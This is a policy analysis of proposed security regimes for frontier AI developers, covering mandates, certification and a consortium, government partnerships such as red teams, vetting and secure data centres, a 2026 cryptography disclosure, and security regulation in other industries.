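SecureAI Authorization, the second scheme, would apply only to developers whose models federal agencies use. The White House budget office could start it with a policy memo and new contract terms, without a new law. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. The programme office would first decide how sensitive the work is. An accredited outside assessor would test the developer's security, and the developer would submit a security plan. If the developer passed, it would receive an authorisation valid for perhaps two years, which the office could suspend or revoke.

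The regime would require SL1–SL3 protection for data such as personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and SL5 for Secret and Top Secret material. The top tier is therefore stricter on paper than anything in SAFE-AI. No developer has reached SL5, so the government would have to relax the requirement or go several years without frontier models for its most sensitive work. A developer could also settle for a lower tier or not sell to the government.

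In the third scheme, AI companies would set up a consortium, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Developers and security experts would write its standards, and government representatives could attend but not vote. A company that joined would register its models, assess itself and hire an approved auditor. A committee would then decide whether to certify the company, and a neutral panel would hear disputes. The consortium would publish each member's status and could suspend or expel a member that failed to fix its problems.

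Joining the consortium would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions. Members' knowledge might make the standards more practical, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. But the consortium would rely mainly on publicity to enforce its decisions, and fear of that publicity could deter companies from joining.

*AI Integrity* recommends an even lighter approach, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, would work with CAISI to write voluntary security standards for frontier developers. Companies would choose protections that suited their risks, with no mandatory audits, and government buyers could use the standards as a benchmark. SAFE-AI would also rely on NIST standards, but *AI Integrity* was still calling for them to be written in June 2026.

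### What a mandate does well

SAFE-AI would cover every American developer above the threshold, including those that don't want federal contracts or a certificate. This is its clearest advantage over the voluntary schemes, which could leave some developers as easy targets.

A mandate also puts similar burdens on competitors. Anthropic wants confidence in its rivals before it follows its own industry-wide recommendations, and inspections could provide it. But this reassurance covers only domestic rivals, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could help foreign developers, such as those in China, who may not face similar ones.

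A company can rewrite its own security policy or leave a consortium when its obligations become inconvenient, but it cannot opt out of a law. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin et al., 2025) reports the experience of 22 people who had written, applied or audited the security rules for the US power grid. All agreed that the rules matter and provide a baseline, and 17 considered fines essential. Most had worked for the companies that have to comply, so their support for the rules carries some weight, though their complaints about the burden perhaps carry a little less.

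### Working to the checklist

A company can follow every rule in a security standard and still be vulnerable to attack. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) went line by line through three American standards, which protect tax records, payment cards and the power grid, looking for what could still go wrong if an organisation followed them to the letter. They found 148 problems. Some passages were too vague, some left out necessary steps, some were impossible to enforce, and some would directly expose data.

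Four experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers prioritised the riskiest problems for review, so the rest may be less serious. The study did not measure how much less secure organisations would be without the standards.

All four experts had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, which NIST says was never the intention. Auditing this way favours the cheapest measure that meets the requirement. The Internet Security Alliance, Clinton's industry group, points out that a company gets the same credit for the simplest antivirus program as for a much better and more expensive one. Stevens and colleagues add that many organisations do the required work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. Some have redesigned their networks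 so that fewer systems are audited.

If a rule covers only model weights, a developer has little reason to spend its compliance budget on anything else. It could guard its official store of weights and neglect the rest, including its know-how. RAND notes that a developer can keep its weights on central servers, whereas its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

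Art Gilliland, who runs the security company Delinea, wrote in CyberScoop's *The AI security race needs accountability, not overregulation* that compliance regimes often lead organisations to work towards requirements instead of outcomes. He would avoid direct regulation and impose consequences on companies that cause harm. That approach is poorly suited to theft, because a company would face the consequences after the thief had the model weights.

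A better remedy is to test the defences directly. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, argues that AI, automation and continuous testing could replace checklists and make regulation faster and cheaper. Continuous scans would at least stop companies from fixing their security only before an audit.

But scanners look for known weaknesses, and capable states also use "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. RAND cites Google data showing that outsiders catch attackers using about 30 zero-days a year, which is a lower bound on the number used. Defences that work against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with 50. Scans can therefore show that a company is protected against ordinary criminals, but a regulator needs something like SAFE-AI's government red teams to learn how the company would fare against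 a state.

### Outdated rules and inspectors who know too little

A grid standard described by Sahin and colleagues requires passwords of at least eight characters, with at least three types of character. Security specialists now favour longer, simpler passphrases, but an interviewee who had both applied and audited the standards said this rule does not allow them. Sixteen of the 22 interviewees said that prescriptive rules can become insecure in this way if nobody updates them often.

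Updating standards is slow. One interviewee estimated that a new grid standard takes two to four years to come into force. Many organisations have to agree on it, and the volunteers who draft it have other jobs. Drafters finished one recent standard in about a year because the federal energy regulator had ordered it, but an interviewee doubted that people understood how much it would burden utilities. A frontier AI rule that took even two years could easily describe systems that developers no longer use.

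Flaws in security standards can persist even after someone points them out. Stevens and colleagues found no clear procedure for reporting them. The payment-card council changed its standard after hearing from the researchers, but according to the slides for *Compliance Cautions*, the US tax agency ignored every call, text and email.

An outcome-based rule should last longer because the goal stays the same when companies change their methods. Regular reviews and a channel for reporting flaws would help with the remaining prescriptive rules. Gekker and colleagues also want standards to explain how a company should handle a threat the current requirements do not cover. SAFE-AI's compute thresholds will also need revision if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Its board could change them without going back to Congress.

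The people who write and enforce the rules may also know less than the people they regulate. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2013) argues that private companies have the best information about threats and defences, so legislatures should deliberately give them influence over the rules, a kind of intentional regulatory capture. But companies could use this influence for their own benefit. One interviewee in Sahin and colleagues' study had seen small utilities send people to drafting teams just to keep facilities like theirs out of a standard.

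Thaw's premise is also only partly true of frontier AI. Developers know their own systems best, but intelligence agencies probably know more about foreign spies. Gekker and colleagues say that public research and disclosures reveal only a fraction of real attacks, especially those on targets as valuable as frontier AI. A regulator that consults only the industry will miss much of the threat, so it also needs help from the agencies.

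Inspectors need their own expertise. Sixteen interviewees complained about grid auditors who came from ordinary IT and did not understand power systems, so utilities had to teach them during the audit. SAFE-AI would hire specialists in AI security, and because there are few frontier developers, its inspectors could get to know each one well. They would need that knowledge because compliance with outcome-based rules, which stay relevant longest, is also the hardest to judge. Six interviewees said that such rules had made grid audits more complex and exhausting because auditors and utilities interpreted the rules differently.

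### Duties and costs beyond a company's means

A law could require every frontier developer to reach SL5 by 2028. If the experts' estimate of at least five years is right, all of them would miss the deadline. The regulator would then have to shut down the whole frontier industry or ignore its own rule, and either choice would damage the regime.

SAFE-AI largely avoids this by aiming for SL3 and SL4, which developers can probably pay for themselves. Gekker and colleagues also suggest pilot programmes, in which a government would test requirements before imposing them on everyone, and a safe harbour for companies that follow verified best practice. But if a company could earn that protection by completing a checklist, it would again have a reason to do nothing more.

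A rule that demands perfection is also impossible to follow. Fourteen interviewees said the grid rules allow no deviation, and one said that a utility that is 99.9% effective at installing software updates is still in violation. Ten wanted regulators to judge a company's security as a whole and tolerate minor lapses. Corrective action plans provide some of this tolerance, because a company that repairs a fault on time avoids a fine. But regulators still have to treat some single failures as serious, because a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once.

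Compliance burdens small firms most because some of the work is the same regardless of a firm's size. One interviewee recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one person. That would be 2% of the working time of a 50-person start-up, but only 0.02% for a company with 5,000 employees. Flexible rules can add to the burden, because a small firm may not have anyone who can turn a broad objective into a security plan. Several interviewees said that small utilities want step-by-step instructions, while large ones prefer to work out the details themselves.

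The SAFE-AI sketch eases the burden of compliance mainly through tiers. A Tier 3 developer can certify itself, and an AI regulator could offer templates, training and advice, as regulators in other industries do. But the sketch sets no lower limit for Tier 3, so a student who trains a tiny model might have to register it. A sensible law would exempt such projects. A start-up with a Tier 1 model is a harder case, because its weights would be as dangerous if stolen as a large company's. The government could help it pay for the required security but could not safely require less.

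## What can governments and AI companies do together?

Mitch and colleagues treat joint work as a fourth option, for policymakers who find compliance regimes too burdensome. They rate it the weakest of the four for security because it helps only the companies that engage with government and leaves companies to regulate themselves. That rating applies to joint work without rules, but joint work can also help companies under a mandate, for whom a warning about a foreign hacking campaign is just as useful.

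Most proposals involve some mixture of six activities, which need very different amounts of law and money.

| Joint work | Legal authority | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Agencies can already issue declassified warnings; companies need legal protection for what they share in return | The state for collecting it, companies for acting on it |
| State red teams | The company's consent, and a programme open to AI developers | The state, if it extends the free service it offers defence contractors |
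| Staff vetting | The existing clearance process for US citizens; new authority for lighter checks | The state and the companies |
| Secure sites | Unsettled; a feasibility study would have to examine it | Mainly the state |
| Research | Existing grant programmes, plus licences for restricted technology | The state, with companies contributing computing power and staff |
| Standards | None while they remain voluntary | Industry, non-profits and the government's standards body |

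### From a secret source to a usable warning

Suppose an American intelligence agency learns that a foreign intelligence service is emailing fake job offers with malicious attachments to engineers at AI companies. The agency's report is classified because it would expose the source, so hardly anyone at the companies is allowed to read it. Mitch and colleagues use a similar phishing campaign to show how a warning could still reach the people who need it.

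The agency's analysts write a "tearline", a declassified version that describes the signs of the attack but not how the agency learned of them. In this case it might list the senders' addresses and a digital fingerprint of the file. They send it to a single lead agency, which forwards it to the security teams at the AI developers. Each team searches its systems for those signs and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and passes the results to the intelligence agencies. Any company that found a match then receives more details.

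Negative answers help show whether the attackers are targeting one company or the whole industry. Removing company names should make companies more willing to answer, although there are so few frontier developers that a rival could probably guess which one had the problem.

The government could also give some AI company employees security clearances. They could then read the full report, but only in a specially protected room, and they could not repeat it to uncleared colleagues who run the defences. A tearline contains less than the full report, but it can be shared with everyone, including those colleagues.

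Clearances are probably more useful for executives, who need to know whether a foreign state is targeting their company. They can't set a sensible security budget without some idea of who is likely to attack. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions.

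Other interviewees said that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies offering it is confusing. Mitch and colleagues therefore want one agency to deal with AI developers. They mention CAISI as a candidate but think CISA or the NSA may be better at intelligence work. They also recommend asking developers what they need before sending them anything, because a security team with too many warnings may miss an important one. The government would also have to make threats to AI developers a high enough intelligence priority for agencies to collect the information.

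Companies may fear legal trouble if they report what they find. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection, but Congress passed it before frontier AI existed and set it to expire in September 2025, so the protection depends on renewals. Mitch and colleagues want the law to explicitly cover AI developers and AI-specific flaws.

Parts of this system already exist. In 2023, the NSA set up an AI Security Center, which shares threat intelligence with defence contractors. The NSA's website now lists a Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently the same body renamed to match the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. CISA runs a forum that anonymises and circulates unclassified reports, and it has held exercises with AI companies. Leading developers also exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In July 2025, the administration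 proposed a dedicated information-sharing centre for AI, like those in finance and energy. Gekker and colleagues were still recommending one in 2026.

### Testing by state red teams

A government red team first agrees with the company on what it may attack and who will see the results. It then tries to break in as a foreign intelligence service would, and gives the company a list of weaknesses in order of urgency. It can imitate methods it knows only from classified intelligence, without telling the company where it learned them.

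State teams can also test for longer. A CISA team once spent eight months on one federal agency, including nearly 200 days testing its defences. Mitch and colleagues looked at several providers' websites and found that commercial tests typically last two to three months. A longer test is more realistic because capable states often try to stay hidden in a network for a long time.

Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly, so the tests would partly be a form of regulation. The agencies would also risk losing tools they use against foreign targets, because a company that discovers a secret flaw in its software will want to fix it. Gekker and colleagues say that any agreement must protect the government's tools as well as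 the company's systems.

Companies have their own reasons to hesitate, since a test could expose trade secrets or customers' data, interrupt work, or give the government reasons to scrutinise them more closely. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the government's attackers work openly with the company's defenders, who watch each step and improve their alarms as they go. This is a good way to build trust, although it reveals little about whether the defenders would notice a real intruder.

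The NSA and CISA already test the security of some private companies for free, mainly defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. These tests can also help other companies. In October 2023, the agencies published the ten most common configuration mistakes their teams had found in large organisations. Extending the service to AI developers would be hard without more staff, because military red teams are already overstretched and CISA lost red-team staff in the government cuts of early 2025. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed red-team partnerships among the projects that somebody could start or expand, so a full programme for frontier developers probably did not exist then.

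### Vetting staff

The indebted engineer who took money from a foreign intelligence service to copy model weights had passed a commercial background check. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for governments to vet employees more thoroughly.

If he needed a full security clearance, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would investigate his finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and much else before he got access. Afterwards, the agency would keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases, so it might notice his debts before a foreign intelligence service used them. Only US citizens can get this clearance.

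The DCSA could instead run only selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, and let the company decide what to do about the results. This might work for foreign nationals, but the agency would need new legal authority and procedures. In the simplest option, a company submits names, and an agency checks them against security databases and answers "pass" or "fail". The engineer would probably pass, because debt does not put people on watchlists.

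Governments already use name checks in other industries. Chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorist watchlist, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. American port workers undergo identity, criminal and terrorism checks. But these checks screen mainly for people already under suspicion, while a foreign intelligence service would prefer to recruit someone with a clean record.

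Better identity checks would also help against hiring fraud. Gekker and colleagues report that North Koreans have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs at American companies.

More vetting has drawbacks for companies and staff. Databases contain errors, so innocent people could lose their jobs, and investigators would handle very private information. California restricts when employers may ask about criminal records, and Nevo thinks AI companies may need exceptions to employment law, as nuclear power already has. The DCSA also had a large backlog of investigations in 2025. Vetting only the few people who can reach the weights would limit all these problems.

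Some AI companies have reportedly tightened their screening, and Google already handles classified information. Gekker and colleagues want the government to help more developers get facility clearances, which a company needs to do classified work on its own premises. They say some government support for vetting is new or partly under way, while other parts still need new laws or institutions.

### Secure sites

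The US Department of Energy has protected nuclear material and weapons secrets for decades. Its early partnerships with AI companies have focused on scientific research, but Gekker and colleagues think the same sites and security rules could support frontier AI development.

Nevo proposes building full-scale SL5 data centres in three steps. CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Energy would first study which existing buildings they could convert, what a new one would require, and what legal authority they would need. One of the two departments would then build or fund small prototypes that could run finished models but not train new ones. The full-scale centres would follow. The armed forces would provide physical security, intelligence agencies would look for spies, and only vetted people with a reason to be there could enter.

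The prototypes might be the best part of the plan. Besides handling sensitive government work, they could secure a model in an emergency if its developer discovered only after training that it was dangerous. The developer could move the model there without waiting years for a full-scale site. But this would work only if nobody had already stolen the weights and the developer deleted every other copy, which would mean giving up ordinary sales of the model.

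Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the most capable states. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still presented secure sites for frontier developers as a proposal.

### Nevo's sprint and shared research

Secure sites are one of five parts of the national "sprint" towards SL5 that Nevo proposed in 2025. The White House's National Security Council and science office would coordinate the work over two to three years.

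| Part | Main work | Proposed leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code AI companies rely on, rewrite insecure parts, and prove mathematically that critical programs behave as intended | NSA, CISA and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
| Hardware | Develop tamper-resistant chips and test them, map supply chains, and perhaps stockpile vital components | DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department, with CISA or CAISI running test sites |
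| Personnel | Screen staff, control access to weights, and protect employees who receive threats | CISA, DCSA and CAISI |
| Facilities | Study, prototype and build SL5 data centres | Departments of Defense and Energy, with CAISI helping on the study |
| Integrated operations | Attack AI systems to test them, and collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

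Most of the research would be in software and hardware. Leading AI developers can have billions of lines of code, too many to check by hand. DARPA already funds work on automatically translating programs from C, which is prone to memory errors, into the safer language Rust. Nevo would expand this work and add a programme for frontier AI.

Governments own technology that prevents hardware tampering and stops equipment from leaking information through electromagnetic signals. Companies can't easily develop this technology themselves, and governments have kept some of it secret. Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of it to chip makers. New research should at least produce prototypes that work under realistic conditions, so that companies can turn them into products.

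Mitch and colleagues suggest several joint projects for companies and agencies. One is confidential computing, in which a chip isolates data, such as model weights, while processing it. New AI chips already offer this, but as of 2025 nobody had made it work at the scale of frontier training. Another is a tamper-resistant module that could hold an entire frontier model. Agencies that need secure computing could build the first large prototypes with the biggest computing companies. The results would help standards bodies decide what to require.

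Nevo's proposal has no budget apart from the tens of billions of dollars for full-scale data centres. Its schedule also looks optimistic next to the five years or more that Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take, especially since Nevo is a senior author of that paper. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if the sprint produces the tools for SL5 and leaves most of the construction until later. Nevo does describe the aim as "optionality", meaning that agencies and companies could adopt the tools if AI became important enough to national security.

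Each part would be useful on its own, so the government could begin with code audits and hardware research, and decide on the expensive buildings after seeing the results of the feasibility study and prototypes.

### A draft standard for SL5

Companies and agencies that want to build for SL5 need to agree on what it requires. The most detailed attempt so far to define those requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. By 2026, its technical group had 100 people. A separate group of security leaders from the AI industry advises the task force on its direction. The Institute for Security and Technology lists task force working groups for machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. These groups compare current practice with what SL5 needs and build prototypes to fill the gaps.

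The Task Force based its draft on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard, such as a limit on who may enter a server room. The draft is an "overlay", which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. Thiergart and colleagues published it in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. It has 43 controls in ten families. Some developers already refer to the catalogue in their security policies, which should make the draft easier for developers and auditors to apply.

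The Task Force started with the slowest work, on buildings, hardware and staff, so that it could meet its target of 2028 or 2029. This order is sensible, but mistakes in this work will be expensive. A company can rewrite a bad software rule in a few months, but a data centre built to the wrong specification may be useless for SL5. Prototypes would help catch such errors before construction starts.

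Government specialists can contribute what they know about attackers, and NIST could give the standard official status. Neither step requires much money or new law, so standards are one of the easiest kinds of joint work to start. However, the standard will bind companies only if a law, regulator or contract requires it.

Official standards have gaps well below SL5. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, staging mock attempts to steal them, and vetting investors.

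NIST normally consults widely and publishes drafts for comment, which may be too slow for AI. In 2025 it was testing a faster process called "Zero Drafts", in which it produces an early version for others to improve. Mitch and colleagues warn that the faster process could make a method hard to change before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

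AI companies initiated the most prominent recent example of joint work with government. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say which agency they told first.

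On 2 December, three days before that statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told the public that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

On the same day, the NSA advised owners of national security systems, such as classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used on websites, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Eight technology companies supported the faster switch, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The agencies could act quickly partly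 because they already had a remedy. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the same transition.

The two announcements sounded contradictory, but an urgent switch can make sense without an immediate threat. The NSA release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A military secret they intercept today may still be valuable when they learn to read it.

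On 3 December, NIST (2026) also urged organisations to switch faster and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It had assessed research "reported by Anthropic", probably the papers on lattice cryptography that the company published on 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to those papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The companies have not named the vulnerable algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A thief with a copy of such a model might be able to repeat the discoveries. Both companies also plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

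Some outsiders learned more than the public did. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, and they too saw no immediate threat.

This was a partnership because both sides contributed knowledge and shared decisions about disclosure. The companies made the discovery, and the agencies could direct the owners of sensitive government networks and get everyone else's attention. But the companies mentioned no law that required them to report what they had found. Another developer might have kept quiet or published the details immediately.

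Secrecy also made the warning harder to use. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST had said very little and that, as he understood it, those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the administration and both companies tried to calm them on 5 December. Naming the weak algorithms would have told attackers where to look, but without the names, organisations that had not been briefed had to guess which systems to replace first.

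## What happened when other industries were given security rules?

American electricity companies once protected the grid voluntarily, much as Anthropic and OpenAI apparently chose to report their cryptographic discoveries. Defence contractors spent years vouching for their own computer security. Mitch and colleagues collected findings on these and other industries from auditors and inspectors general (the watchdogs inside federal departments). Most of the security regimes had a serious weakness, but the weaknesses differed, and only some of them would be a problem for a regulator of AI developers.

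### Electricity: from voluntary standards to fines

In 1965, a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities rely on each other for electricity when demand is high, so one company that neglects reliability or security can destabilise the whole grid. NERC's standards were supposed to bring such companies up to a common minimum.

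NERC could not force anyone to follow its standards, and some companies didn't fully do so, so it asked Congress for legal powers to enforce them. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the standards mandatory and let NERC penalise violations. An industry body had reason to ask for compulsion, because a careful utility gains less from its precautions if its neighbours take none. Anthropic makes much the same point about AI developers.

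The grid is now co-regulated. The industry drafts the standards through NERC, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them. Ten standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection, cover cyber and physical attacks.

The standards were legally binding but still incomplete. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that they left out some of the best practices recommended by a leading standards body. Mitch and colleagues see this as a risk of letting an industry write its own rules. Still, most of the grid specialists Sahin and colleagues interviewed considered fines essential, and NERC's experience before 2005 suggests they were right.

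### Defence contractors: eight years of self-reporting

Since 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not classified) to follow a NIST security standard. For eight years, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to report whether they met the standard's 110 requirements.

Many defense contractors did not follow the security rules in their contracts. When the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of contractors in 2019, some lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), managed known vulnerabilities badly or protected sensitive information poorly. In 2022, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ten is a small sample,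 and a company can break one of the 110 requirements without being in much danger, but the failings found in 2019 were basic.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019, simplified after complaints about cost and complexity, and finalised in 2024. CMMC kept the NIST standard and added a system for checking compliance.

| Level | Which contractors | Security requirements | Planned check |
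|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with only basic contract information | 15 | Yearly self-assessment |
| 2 | Those with controlled unclassified information | 110 | For many, an outside assessment every three years |
| 3 | Those on high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Additional measures from a stricter NIST standard | Assessment by the government |

Self-assessments began in November 2025, and outside assessments were due a year later. An assessor would read a contractor's policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of its defences.

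The programme had far too few assessors. In March 2026, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* warned that external factors could impede it. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reported that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification. By late 2025, the system had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. If every certificate lasted three years and assessors worked alone, each would have to complete about 42 assessments a year. The Pentagon could have issued waivers to contractors waiting for assessment, but GAO warned that relying on waivers would undermine the programme's purpose.

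On 13 July 2026, four months before the outside assessments were due to start, the Pentagon suspended them. Its main reason was the burden on small businesses. Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, called the programme an "untenable barrier". The Pentagon had estimated that a small company would pay about $102,000 for its first outside assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessors, with the rest going on preparation and paperwork. The Small Business Administration estimated that total costs could reach $594,000, including new systems, staff and repairs to weak defences.

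If both estimates are right, the assessment accounts for only about a sixth of the larger one. Most of the rest pays for security that contractors with sensitive information should have had since 2017, so suspending the assessments saves them the larger sum only if they keep breaking the rules. Some small subcontractors that handle no sensitive information have a better complaint. CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly require them to get Level 2 certification in case they handle it later.

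The Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, still requires self-assessments and conducts some assessments itself, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. Contractors that lie about their security also risk prosecution for fraud. The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money, against companies that allegedly broke their cybersecurity obligations, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. This gives contractors some reason to be honest, but the government can punish a lie only if somebody discovers it.

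Defense contractors' self-assessments have not become obviously more trustworthy. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted their accuracy.

Contractors sent the Pentagon more than 1,100 responses about reform, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Their support is unsurprising, since they would have paid for the assessments. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants a more dynamic system that depends less on what an assessor sees on a single day. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who used to hold that job, argued against loosening the standard. In late October, a Pentagon task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps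 to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Nine years after the requirement took effect, the Pentagon still has no routine independent check on most of the contractors it covers.

### Chemical plants: a regime that expired

About 45,000 American facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. The Department of Homeland Security created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing these chemicals. The programme, later run by the cybersecurity agency CISA, concentrated on the roughly 3,200 facilities that had enough dangerous material to count as high-risk.

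Each of these facilities had to meet 18 standards in areas such as access, cyber security and staff checks. The standards set outcomes and let each facility choose how to achieve them. A factory might build a fence, while a university that kept chemicals in one laboratory could control access to the building instead of fencing the whole campus. Each facility wrote a security plan, government staff helped to refine it, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Inspectors found problems such as intrusion alarms that nobody monitored and missing background checks, and the agency could order a facility to fix them.

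This was a sensible design, but GAO found in 2020 that the department had not reviewed or updated its cyber security guidance for more than ten years, and that some facilities considered it irrelevant. An outcome-based standard can go out of date even if its goal stays the same, because companies and inspectors depend on the guidance to know what will satisfy the standard.

The programme's legal authority was temporary, and Congress let it expire on 28 July 2023. The programme had little organised opposition, and the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). But Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage just before the Senate's summer break, Axios (2023) reported, and the industry worried about the consequences. Murray, then CISA's head of chemical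 security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no such regulatory programme for the first time in 15 years.

The programme had still not been restored in September 2026, when GAO's *Chemical Security* described the effects of its ending. CISA can no longer require facilities to report their chemicals, assess their security or fix a weakness. Officials and companies agreed that the worst loss was the screening of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. When the programme ended, it was continuously checking about 500,000 people, and the department says it identified 13 who were on the list. Being on a watchlist does not prove that someone planned an attack, but the screening was a very cheap precaution, costing CISA about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person. Companies cannot do this screening themselves because they have no access to the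 list.

CISA's voluntary ChemLock programme provided free site assessments, exercises and training, and the agency expanded it after CFATS ended. Then CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in one year, and most of the site assessments stopped. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. They missed the experts who knew their plants and with whom they could discuss weaknesses without fear of punishment. GAO recommended that CISA develop options for voluntary watchlist checks, but the department disagreed, partly because it no longer had the legal framework that CFATS had provided.

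### Nuclear plants: no licence, no electricity

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear power plant in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the commission its authority. Regulators wanted to prevent radioactive releases, which would hurt the public more than the operator.

The commission publishes proposed rules for comment and estimates their costs and benefits before it adopts them. Once a plant has a licence, its operator must regularly report performance measures and any event that could compromise security. The commission sends inspectors where problems recur or could have serious effects. It posts violations and fines on its website, and can change, suspend or revoke a licence. Operators also review one another's plants through an industry body.

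The licence gives the NRC more leverage than most other regulators have. A defence contractor that dislikes the Pentagon's rules can sell to someone else, but a nuclear operator cannot operate without a licence. Nuclear sites are also few and large, which makes close inspection practical. Mitch and colleagues report no breakdown in the nuclear regime like those in the other industries, although this does not prove that the regime produces better security.

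An AI licence could work similarly, barring developers from training or deploying models above a certain scale until a regulator had approved their security. SAFE-AI comes close to this, with its approved security plans and its power to halt training. Licensing would cause delays, which matter more to a company that releases several models a year than to one whose plant runs for decades.

Nuclear regulation also has an advantage that a licence cannot provide, because operators can detect missing fuel by counting it. A spy who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so counting would not reveal the theft. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that international governance like that for nuclear technology may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that others can monitor.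 A frontier developer's data centre fits this description much better than a stolen copy of the weights does.

### Health records, cloud services and payment cards

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients' records at more than a million hospitals, insurers and other organisations. The health department at first relied mainly on their self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. From 2010 to 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30%, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. At one point there were 60 investigators, so each would have been responsible for more than 16,000 organisations. In 2024, the department's inspector general concluded that the audits were too narrow to show whether organisations protected their records well.

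FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, had trouble keeping up with demand. GAO reported in 2024 that some agencies had stopped waiting and used services without the required approval. A slow approval process can therefore make security worse if the people who need the product can get around it.

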